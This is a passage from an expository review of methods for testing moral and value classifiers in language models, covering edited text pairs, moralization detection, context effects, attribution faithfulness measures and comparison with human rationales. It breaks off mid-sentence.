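A prompt that ends in "is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of conduct and contains the word "morally". To separate these three features, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally, pairs that differ by another standard (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or quality of evidence), and descriptive pairs that involve no judgment of conduct. They gave each phrase to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone.

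The models were good at recognising which standard a phrase involved. After five example sentences, they had to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of". For 81 to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, the word for the standard the annotators had chosen got the highest probability of the five. So the models can usually identify moral content without the word "morally". But most of the internal patterns that had seemed to represent moral content responded mainly to that word. A test without the second version of each prompt would have missed this.

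These results concern language models completing short phrases, not value classifiers labelling tweets. "Moral" was also a single category covering harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, so a model could do well without being able to distinguish cheating from betrayal.

### Problems with edited texts

Edited texts can sound unnatural. "He betrayed his nervousness" is grammatical but unusual, and a classifier may react to the odd wording rather than to the change in meaning. Liga and colleagues used the same four sentence templates for moral and other normative pairs, and gave both versions of each pair the same number of tokens. They also repeated their main test on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark they did not write, and the result held.

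An edit can also change more than one value. Mocking a crying child, for example, is both unkind and impolite. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories therefore rated 242 pairs, scoring each of the five standards separately from 0 to 3. A pair stayed in the set if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and type of standard, and if its median moral rating was high enough for a moral pair or low enough for a pair with another standard. This left 227 pairs. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the others.

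A test of value classifiers would need separate ratings for each moral element, because an edit that removed cheating and added harm might not change the overall moral rating.

A classifier can pass a test by detecting an editor's habits, such as always adding "not" to make the worse version. Liga and colleagues allowed no two pairs to share half of their content words, and wrote down their hypotheses before running the models on the new pairs. They also found that parts of a model look more specific to morality when tested on the same pairs used to select them. Similarly, someone who rewrites a sentence until the classifier fails has found a real error, but doesn't know from this how common such errors are.

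Filtering by agreement favours pairs that nearly everyone reads the same way, but people often read context-specific expressions differently. If a researcher replaced "Freddie Gray" with the name of an unknown man, raters who hadn't followed the Baltimore protests might disagree with those who had, and the filter would drop the pair.

### Mentioning a value and using it to press a demand

The test that keeps a moral word and changes its role can also use existing texts, which offer more examples but less control. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and non-fiction books. They found the passages by searching for 3,000 dictionary words that can indicate morality, so every passage contains at least one of these words.

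They then separated passages that only mention a value from "moralizations", which use a value to support a demand. In one moralization, the writer accuses a mayor of staying silent on child poverty and calls for politicians to be held accountable. A passage that only reports that researchers collected data on child poverty is not a moralization. The demand can also be implicit, as when a writer complains that women still earn less than men despite the constitution's promise of equality.

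Becker and colleagues tested five language models with seven prompts each. The table gives each model's macro F1 over the two classes with the shortest prompt and with its best prompt. None of these models is among the strongest today.

| Model | Minimal instructions | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 |
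| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

With minimal instructions, the models labeled far too many passages as moralizations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's published accuracy and recall imply that it mislabeled nearly nine in ten neutral passages this way. Every model improved with better prompts, which explained that a moralization needs a value, a demand and an argument linking them, so part of the early failure came from misunderstanding the task.

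The human labels are uncertain as well. When three experts reread the neutral passages in the test set, they reclassified 278 as moralizations. Moralizations make up 45% of the test set in the corpus statistics, but the published scores are only possible if the share was about 31%. Becker and colleagues may have scored the models against an earlier version of the labels, in which case the models were right to flag some of the passages counted as apparent false alarms.

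Two students and three experts labelled 150 passages. The students called 23 to 24% of them moralizations, the experts averaged 38%, and the models averaged 59%. Compared with the majority human label, the models produced 729 false alarms and 85 misses across all prompts. Some false alarms came from neutral uses of moral words, such as a history of the world wars that describes massacres and recklessness. Others came from passages that were borderline or lacked context. In 51 of the misses, the model overlooked the moralization's demand, and in 43 of those 51 the demand was implicit.

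Becker and colleagues suggest that the models rely strongly on surface cues. In 31 passages, at least 80% of the people and at least 80% of the model runs identified a moralization, and 28 of these had five or more moral words. Of the 36 passages that both groups agreed were neutral, only 9 had that many. This evidence fits their suggestion but can't establish it, because moral words are more common in real moralizations, so a model that counted them would often give the same answer as one that understood the argument.

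Edits could test whether a model responds to a demand for action or counts moral words. A researcher could add "The city must act on these findings now" to the passage about data on child poverty and remove the demand from the passage about the mayor. Both edits can keep the number of moral words the same, so a model that counts them would give the same answers as before.

### Adding the rest of the document

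*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) measured how much the surrounding document helps a model label a sentence in the corpus of news articles and political manifestos labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. The models labelled the same 14,569 test sentences in three conditions: the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two sentences on either side, and the sentence with the full document (or as much of it as fitted, for the encoders).

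The researchers also tested each condition with added moral knowledge. They wrote 58 short texts with definitions of the values, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values, and software added the two texts closest in meaning to each input. DeBERTa-v3 is a later encoder in the BERT family, and the other three are older open language models that were only prompted. Each cell gives macro F1 without the added knowledge, then with it.

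| Model | Sentence alone | Nearby sentences | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 base (184 million parameters) | 0.260, 0.273 | 0.280, 0.301 | 0.285, 0.314 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large (435 million) | 0.242, 0.258 | 0.207, 0.231 | 0.280, 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198, 0.219 | 0.194, 0.217 | 0.181, 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215, 0.241 | 0.193, 0.218 | 0.171, 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208, 0.236 | 0.216, 0.241 | 0.202, 0.220 |

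Including the full document raised the scores of both encoders but lowered those of all three language models, Qwen's the most. Including nearby sentences raised the smaller encoder's score and lowered the larger one's. The larger encoder scored below the smaller one in every condition, so size did not reliably help. The added knowledge raised the average score in all 15 comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.030.

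For the language models, adding the surrounding text changes only the input, because the same model receives a longer prompt. The encoders, however, had to be retrained for each kind of input. Their gains show that documents contain information an encoder can learn to use, which is a weaker finding than showing that a given classifier classifies a sentence differently because of the surrounding text.

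The average gains are the net result of many changes in both directions. Giving the smaller encoder the document instead of the sentence changed its set of labels for 52.8% of sentences. Of these, 25% became completely correct, 18% stopped being correct, and 57% were wrong both times.

Some of the changes seem to correct errors caused by surface cues. One sentence reported that house prices had risen by less than 1% in a year. From the sentence alone, the encoder predicted achievement, apparently because of the wording about rising prices. When it also had the document and the added knowledge, it correctly predicted no value.

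The extra text can also cause errors. In an article on immigration, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The encoder correctly labelled this as conformity to rules, but when it was also given texts about societal security, it added that value too. Yeste and Rosso conclude that in such cases the model wrongly treats a relevant topic as an expressed value.

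To find out why the added knowledge helped, the researchers replaced the two selected texts with two random ones from the same collection. With the full document, random texts raised Gemma's score by only 0.001, and selected texts raised it by a further 0.020. The smaller encoder was retrained for the comparison, and its score rose from 0.285 to 0.311 with random texts and to 0.314 with selected ones. Gemma therefore benefited from relevant knowledge, while the encoder benefited mostly from having any definitions in its input, whether or not they were relevant.

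The study didn't include a control that replaces the rest of an article with a passage of equal length from another article, which would show whether the content of the surrounding document matters. It also only adds a sentence's true context, so the correct label never changes. It therefore can't show whether a model would change its label for "This has to stop" from harm to degradation when the sentence before it is different.

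### Values that a single sentence leaves implicit

An earlier study of the same corpus, *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), examined how much a classifier can learn from one sentence at a time. A DeBERTa encoder reached an F1 of 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expresses any value. Yeste and Rosso call this reliable, but labelling every test sentence as expressing a value would score 0.67, because about 51% of them do.

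The scores for individual values varied widely, and frequency explains only part of the difference.

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

Yeste and Rosso attribute the high scores for nature and tradition to distinctive words, such as those about the climate or religion. Writers often express self-direction and interpersonal conformity implicitly, without any particular words that mark them. More examples might help with humility, but self-direction of action already has more examples than nature.

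A classifier could score well on the value "nature" just by recognising the word "climate", so the value with the best score may be the one whose score is the weakest evidence of learning. Researchers could test this with a sentence that expresses the value without the usual words, such as "Our grandchildren should be able to swim in this river", and one that mentions climate without expressing the value, such as "The climate conference opens on Monday".

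Adding the previous two sentences and their value labels raised average F1 only from 0.315 to 0.317, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Earlier sentences should help when a sentence leaves its value implicit, but the encoder was trained with the correct labels for those earlier sentences and tested with predicted ones, which may have made the labels less useful.

The later study found a larger gain of 0.020 from nearby sentences for its smaller encoder, but its window also included the sentences that follow. The full document helped most with hedonism, face and tradition, which gained 0.09 to 0.10 each, while nature gained only 0.02. The small gain for nature fits the idea that distinctive words make context less necessary, but tradition also has distinctive words and gained 0.086.

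Gains of this size also depend on the threshold for assigning a label. In the single-sentence study, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.3 raised average F1 from 0.282 to 0.315. That increase is larger than the smaller encoder's gain from the full document in the later study. The later study used a threshold of 0.18 in every condition, so part of the gain could come from longer inputs shifting all of an encoder's probabilities up or down.

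## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Edited texts show how a classifier responds to the changes a researcher thought of making. Attribution methods score every word, including cues nobody suspected, but the scores are estimates, and different methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the name "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth, all for the same BERT prediction. A researcher checking whether the classifier relies on names can't tell from these scores which method to believe.

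### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it agrees with the reasons people give. Suppose a classifier labels a tweet about hurricane relief as expressing care because it contains "#Sandy". A faithful explanation would mark the hashtag, even though no person would give that reason. An explanation that marked "rescue" and "families" instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

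Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide its failures. The risk is high with value classifiers, because an analyst who chooses the method with the most sensible-looking highlights will tend to choose one that hides the model's reliance on surface cues. Odd highlights aren't evidence of faithfulness either, since a poor estimate of word importance can also rank a hashtag first.

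Measuring how well an explanation agrees with people can't replace testing it on the model. In experiments on sentence pairs, *Reading Why* (2026) found that deleting the top-ranked words revealed differences between explanation methods that agreement with annotators did not.

### Removing and keeping the marked words

The two most common measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness, the fall in the label's probability when a researcher removes the marked words, and sufficiency, the fall when the researcher keeps only those words:

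$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid R)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $\hat y$ is the label the model gives it, $R$ is the set of marked words, and $x\setminus R$ is the text without them. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

In an invented example, a classifier gives "#Sandy volunteers rescue stranded families" a probability of 0.90 for care.

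| Marked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#Sandy" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "rescue", "families" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Most people would prefer the second explanation, but both measures favour the first.

Researchers should report both measures because either can mislead on its own. Suppose a tweet contains "unfair" and "unjust", and either word is enough for the model to predict the cheating label. An explanation that marks only "unfair" then scores zero on both measures, which is the worst result for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

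Comprehensiveness also tends to rise with the number of marked words, so comparisons between methods need explanations of equal length. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) average the scores over explanation lengths of one to five tokens for short texts and 1 to 5% of the tokens for long ones.

Comprehensiveness favours leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it. If an explanation may mark only one word, and the method and the measure remove words in the same way, leave-one-out always gets the highest possible comprehensiveness. A high score for leave-one-out is therefore partly a result of its similarity to the measure.

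### Incomplete texts

Sun and colleagues repeat a common objection to these measures, which is that the model may behave erratically on an incomplete text. Part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may therefore be due to the text being incomplete, rather than to the loss of "#Sandy" in particular. Keeping only the marked words creates even stranger texts. The same objection applies to masking methods.

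A simple control is to remove the same number of words at random. If that lowers the probability by 0.40 on average, an explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.45 is only slightly better than a random choice of words.

Normalised measures adjust for how far the probability can fall. If the classifier in the example gives an empty text a probability of 0.10 for care, the fall from the full text to the empty one is 0.80. The normalised comprehensiveness of "#Sandy" is then 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Its normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.80, or about 0.88, because researchers usually reverse this measure so that higher is better. Normalising makes scores comparable between more and less confident predictions. It only partly answers the objection, because the model may still behave erratically on a fragment even if it handles an empty text sensibly.

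Retraining addresses the objection more directly. Hooker and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2018, and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text in 2021. The researcher removes the top-scoring words from the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. Incomplete texts are normal for the new model because it was trained on them. But it is not the model the researcher wanted to explain. Without "#Sandy" it might learn to rely on "storm" and stay just as accurate, even though the original model had relied on the hashtag. Retraining therefore measures how much information the words carry about the labels, rather than which words the original model used.

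### Comparisons on moral verdicts and agency

An early comparison on moral language, *Morality in The Mundane* (2023), used comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A BERT-based classifier predicted whether a comment condemned the person's behaviour. The table gives the results for the most accurate version. The first column uses macro F1 to compare the classifier's labels before and after the marked words were removed, so a lower number means that removing them changed more labels. The other two columns are normalised, and higher is better in both.

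| Scores used to choose the words | Same label after removal | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 0.429 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.659 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The study tested six versions of the classifier, and gradient-scaled attention scored better than plain attention and integrated gradients on all three measures in every version. Plain attention had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in three versions and lower in the other three, so the choice between them depended on the model. Randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.34, so a method's score needs to be compared with a random control.

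The paper calls these measures "plausibility", but no person judged the explanations. By the usual definitions, the measures concern faithfulness.

The version in the table had also received extra training that rewarded attention to words from a moral dictionary. This raised the comprehensiveness of gradient-scaled attention from 0.70 to 0.81, so the highlights became better guides to the classifier's behaviour. But the moral words among them aren't a discovery about how classifiers learn morality, since the researchers had trained this one to attend to such words.

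In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed comparison on agency, which in psychology means a focus on goals and the capacity to reach them. Agency is not a moral value, but as with moral values, people express it in many different words. They used BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates the agency of a text, and test texts that included tweets, film reviews and women's accounts of verbal abuse.

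Aghababaei and colleagues first varied the baseline for integrated gradients, the input that stands for an absence of content. A baseline of mask symbols scored worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while zeros, padding symbols and an average embedding did about equally well. Using more than 50 steps to approximate the integral barely changed either score, though the attribution totals became more accurate up to about 300 steps. They chose zeros and 300 steps.

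They then compared this version with three alternatives. DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activity back through the network, and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, took about a tenth of the time but had the worst scores on all four sets of texts. Sequential integrated gradients, which changes only one word at a time, took about ten times as long and scored better only on comprehensiveness for very short texts, up to about ten tokens. GradientSHAP is one fast approximation, so its poor result shouldn't be taken as evidence against SHAP methods that mask words.

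Before psychologists judged the explanations, Aghababaei and colleagues edited them for readability. They deleted scores whose sign went against the text's overall rating, hid scores below the average, and merged the scores of related words, so that "not" and "lazy" appeared as one unit. The edited explanations therefore match what the method computed less closely. In a text with high agency, for example, the psychologists couldn't see which words had lowered the rating. The faithfulness measurements apply to the original scores, not to the edited ones the psychologists approved.

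### Planted cues

Removal tests have no correct answer to check an explanation against, because nobody knows in advance which words the model used. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data.

1. They invent a token that doesn't occur in the dataset, insert it into copies of real texts, and give each copy the label that the token determines. The dataset grows by 20%.
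2. They train one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
3. They test both models on new texts in which the token alone determines the label. The first model should be almost perfect and the second no better than chance, which shows that the first relies on the token.
4. They apply each attribution method to the first model and check whether the planted token comes out on top.

The experiments tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The BERT models trained on a mixture of original and planted texts classified at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, while those trained on the original data classified 50% correctly.

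The cues came in three types. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the two-token cues, some ordinary texts contained only one of the tokens and kept their original label, so the model couldn't rely on one token alone. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, averaged here over the three datasets.

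| Method | Single token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The simplest method performed best. It measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's embedding, without regard to direction, so it can find a suspicious hashtag but can't show which label the hashtag favours. It also performed poorly on the LSTM, where it found only about half of the tokens in two-token cues, so a method that works for one type of network may not work for another.

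The second and third columns are the most relevant to context within a sentence. A value classifier that treats "defiance" as subversion only near "police" has learned a rule about two words, and LIME was much less reliable at finding the tokens in such rules than at finding single tokens.

The mask baseline did better than the zero baseline here, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues found the reverse. The models and tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other. But someone who chose the zero baseline because of its removal scores could have missed more than half of the planted cues in these BERT models.

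Planted cues are easier to learn than real ones. An invented token that always determines the label strongly affects the model, whereas most hurricane tweets don't have the care label, so "#Sandy" is a much weaker signal. Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting an invented hashtag that goes with betrayal in, say, 60% of cases. A perfect score would no longer be possible, so they would have to measure how much the model relies on the hashtag. Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, so their results don't directly validate or discredit the SHAP scores behind Tomea's lexicons.

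### Known answers about context

Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations correctly show which part of a prompt a language model used. They asked a model a question without any context and recorded its answer from memory. For example, it might answer that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. They then added a passage that placed the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should give the passage's words more weight than when the model answers "Newport". Other prompts had two passages with different false answers, so the model's answer showed which passage it had used.

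One study tested four methods on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of the methods, MechLight, was new. It finds the attention head (one of the units in a transformer that compute attention) that most favours the given answer over its rival, then marks the words this head attends to.

Integrated gradients and attention barely helped to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. With a conflicting passage, knowing their five highest scores for the passage's words removed about 9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Leave-one-out removed about 20% and MechLight about 17%, which is better but still far from reliable. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% and leave-one-out about 18%.

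Integrated gradients did much better at locating the answer word. When the model had copied its answer from a single passage, its median score for ranking that word near the top was 0.31, close to MechLight's 0.35 and well above leave-one-out's 0.18 (a score of 1 would mean always first). So integrated gradients can mark a relevant word in a passage without showing whether the model took its answer from that passage.

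The settings may explain part of the weak result. Sun and colleagues ran integrated gradients with padding symbols as the baseline and ten steps, while the method's inventors recommend 20 to 300.

All four methods got worse as passages got longer. In long prompts with two passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. This pattern held even after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. An analyst who uses leave-one-out to find the most influential post in a long thread may therefore pick the most recent post simply because it comes last.

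Removal tests would not have revealed these failures. On questions about capital cities, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B, at 127.9 on the paper's scale, against 118.0 to 122.7 for the others, though it had the lowest for Pythia-6.9B. A good removal score shows that the marked words affect the output, but many words in a prompt can do so without being the source of the answer.

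The same design could work for values. A researcher could give a model the post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible", preceded by one post about women's rights and another about the sanctity of life. If the model labels the last post as degradation only when the post about sanctity is included, the explanation should give the sanctity post a high score. The test would be harder than the one with Ankara, because the model would have to infer the label from the post instead of copying it.

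### Agreement between methods

Several attribution methods can agree on a ranking that is wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested for this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was favourable, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method.

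They then changed the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the lowest was not statistically significant. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative, and none was significant.

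SHAP may have described the probe accurately despite these numbers. In a second version of the experiment, the probe was linear, so its SHAP values were exact and all three methods necessarily gave identical scores. Those scores still had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects in GPT-2. The probe had learned to predict sentiment from the features, while GPT-2 was choosing a next word. The two may rely on different features, so scores that are faithful to the probe could still be a poor guide to GPT-2.

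This mismatch doesn't usually arise with a value classifier, because the researcher explains the same output that they test. It does arise if a researcher trains a probe for fairness on a language model's activations, then uses the probe's attributions to explain how the language model recognises fairness. In either case, explanation methods can agree because they make the same approximations.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP scores for single sentences with scores averaged over many. For the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores predicted the direction of each effect better than the averages did. With the non-linear probe, the averages were better at ranking features by the size of their effects (a correlation of 0.37, against 0.08). If the same holds for words, a lexicon built from many tweets may identify influential words but get the direction of their effect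 wrong in a particular tweet.

In a further test with known answers, the researchers either added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence. They checked whether the attribution scores could identify the features whose activity had changed. SHAP had an AUC of 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads changes over many features, each too small to detect.

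The deletion result matters for value classification because a missing word can change a moral reading as much as an added one. "They took the money" may suggest cheating only because "with permission" is absent. An attribution scores the words in the text, so it may not show that the absence mattered. A researcher can test this by adding the missing words and rerunning the classifier.

### What an analyst may infer

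Suppose an attribution gives "Freddie Gray" the highest score for cheating in a tweet about the Baltimore protests. If nobody has tested the method or the explanation, the score can suggest an edit to try, such as replacing the name, but it is not yet evidence that the classifier relies on the name. The same is true of the word scores in Tomea's lexicons, because neither of Tomea's evaluations tested whether those scores were faithful to the model.

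If the explanation passes a removal test, and removing random words has much less effect, the analyst can say that the classifier's output for this tweet depends on the name. Other words may matter just as much, and part of the effect may come from removal leaving the text incomplete. If the explanation fails the test, other words may be giving the classifier the same information as the name, so the analyst should remove likely substitutes such as "#FreddieGray" together with the name before rejecting the explanation.

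Success on planted cues shows that a method can find cues of that type in that type of model. It is weaker evidence that a particular explanation is correct. If a method finds single tokens but often misses pairs, an analyst can take a high score for a name fairly seriously, but shouldn't conclude from low scores elsewhere that the classifier ignores context.

If an explanation passes all these tests, and its method also finds realistic planted cues in the same classifier, it is good evidence that the name contributed to the label. It doesn't show whether the name is a surface cue or a local expression of injustice, because faithfulness tests compare an explanation only with the model.

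## Comparing explanations with human judgement

Only people can judge whether a name like "Freddie Gray" is a good reason to label a tweet as cheating, so researchers also measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with people's own reasons. Tomea's crowd study measured this only indirectly, because participants compared lists of words without seeing any tweets. In a more direct test, people mark the words in a text that justify its label, and researchers compare them with the words the model's explanation highlights.

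### Marking and scoring rationales

A rationale is the text an annotator marks as the reason for a label. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, collected rationales for the moral labels of 3,000 tweets (1,067 in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian). The tweets come from hate-speech datasets, and about half are hate speech. Native speakers gave each moral tweet one to three of the ten moral elements, starting with the most prominent, and marked the words behind each label. The guidelines asked for the shortest stretch of text that conveys the moral sentiment and discouraged marking the same words for two labels.

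One English tweet in the corpus complains that a mere allegation can now end someone's life, then adds that liberals are mentally ill. It is labelled as both cheating and degradation, with a separate rationale for each. Separate rationales are important for testing value classifiers because a model could assign both labels correctly and still mix up the reasons for them.

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of words that both the model and the person marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

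$$J(M,H)=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M\cup H|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of words the model marked and $H$ is the set the person marked. If a person marks four words and a model marks eight, including those four, they share four words out of eight, so the score is 0.5. A model that marks two of the person's four words and nothing else also scores 2/4, or 0.5, although it marked too few words rather than too many. Token F1, which is F1 computed over marked words, is also the same for both models, at 0.67. Precision and recall distinguish them, since the longer rationale has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while the shorter one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

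Some studies instead count a rationale as a match only if its Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.5. The eight-word rationale scores exactly 0.5 (4/8), so it doesn't match, but it would with one fewer superfluous word (4/7, or 0.57).

The score also depends on how many words the person marked. In a 16-word tweet, a model that marks every word scores 0.25 if the person marked four words and 0.75 if they marked 12, even though it does not choose between words in either case. Researchers should therefore report what a trivial rule, such as marking the whole text, would score on the same data.

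### How closely language models match people

Trager and colleagues asked two language models from 2024 whether each tweet was hate speech, which moral elements it expressed and which words showed this. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and either GPT-4o mini, as named in the paper's text, or GPT-4o, as named in the results. They prompted the models with no examples, with four examples, or with instructions to reason step by step.

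The models were much better at detecting hate speech (F1 of 0.61 to 0.84) than at identifying moral elements (0.18 to 0.44). Of the 24 combinations of model, language and prompt, 19 had a moral F1 below 0.35, and the other five were all Italian. The scoring was lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any label a person had given the tweet.

The next table gives the Jaccard similarity between the models' rationales and the human ones.

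| Language | Llama, no examples | Llama, four examples | Llama, step by step | GPT, no examples | GPT, four examples | GPT, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.347 | 0.147 | 0.308 | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
| Italian | 0.367 | 0.254 | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.294 | 0.414 |
| Persian | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.243 |
| Portuguese | 0.287 | 0.339 | 0.301 | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.099 |

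Giving the models examples lowered the overlap between the text they marked and the text people marked in every language except Portuguese. Step-by-step reasoning raised the overlap only for Llama in Portuguese, and only slightly. Both models marked much more text than people did, which lowers Jaccard similarity even when the marked text includes the right words.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well two people would agree. Two annotators labelled the Portuguese tweets, and Trager and colleagues put the average similarity of their rationales at 0.631. That number is the average of the three published Jaccard scores and the three F1 scores, so it seems to mix two measures. The Jaccard scores alone average 0.59, which is still far above the models' Portuguese scores of 0.10 to 0.34. However, the annotators had discussed their disagreements before the final scores, which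 improved their agreement, and the models' scores involved no such step.

A more lenient version of the measure compares the model's words with each human rationale for the tweet and keeps the best match. It raises Llama's step-by-step score in Portuguese from 0.301 to 0.565, which looks close to the human level. But when a tweet has two labels, the model has two chances to match, and the formula doesn't require the matching words to belong to the label the model chose. A model could answer "harm", mark the words a person had marked for cheating, and get full credit.

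English, Italian and Persian had one annotator each, so there is no human score for comparison. An overlap of 0.41 in Italian might be close to what a second Italian reader would achieve, or well below it. Differences between these languages could also reflect the annotators' habits, for example if the Italian annotator marked longer passages than the English one.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower overlap. GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 each scored 0.11 on Portuguese Instagram comments. The models marked too few words, about two where people marked about five. Two correct words out of five would score about 0.4, so a score of 0.11 implies that, on average, fewer than one of the two words matched. Vargas and colleagues suggest that the models tend to find correct words and miss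 the rest, but this can't fully explain the low score.

The closest evidence on newer models concerns reasons chosen from a list instead of words marked in a text. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. None of these is among the newest now, but they are well ahead of the models from 2024. The models and people judged 500 short moral scenarios, with three people from a pool of five judging each one. If they thought an action was wrong, they chose one or more principles it violated, such as preventing harm, telling the truth or keeping promises.

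The three leading models matched the majority's verdict in 88 to 89% of cases. The next table shows how far the reasons agreed. The first two rows are Jaccard similarities between sets of principles, and the last two are the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

| Reason | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
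| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Explanations from people and models overlap by 0.35, compared with 0.42 between different people. Disagreement among people therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.35 and perfect agreement. However, the models' explanations are far more alike than people's, so three models can't reproduce the variety of reasons that three people would give.

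In one scenario, a driver is asked whether they should pay at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people explained that it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model's explanation was that it was morally wrong. Comparing only the verdicts would have shown perfect agreement. Machidon and colleagues also stress that the models' stated reasons may not be what led to their answers.

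### Training classifiers on human rationales

Researchers can also use human rationales in training, so that the classifier learns to highlight what people would highlight. Vargas and colleagues built the HateBRMoralXplain corpus to do this for hate speech. It contains 7,000 comments, half of them offensive, on the Instagram posts of Brazilian politicians. Two experts gave each comment up to three moral labels and marked a rationale for each label. Their agreement was 0.81 for the first label and 0.61 for the third, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

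The classifiers are BERT models, which add a special token at the start of each text and predict the label from that token's final representation. The attention that this token pays to each word in the last layer serves as the explanation. Ordinary training reduces only the error in the labels. Vargas and colleagues added a penalty for attention that differs from the human marks:

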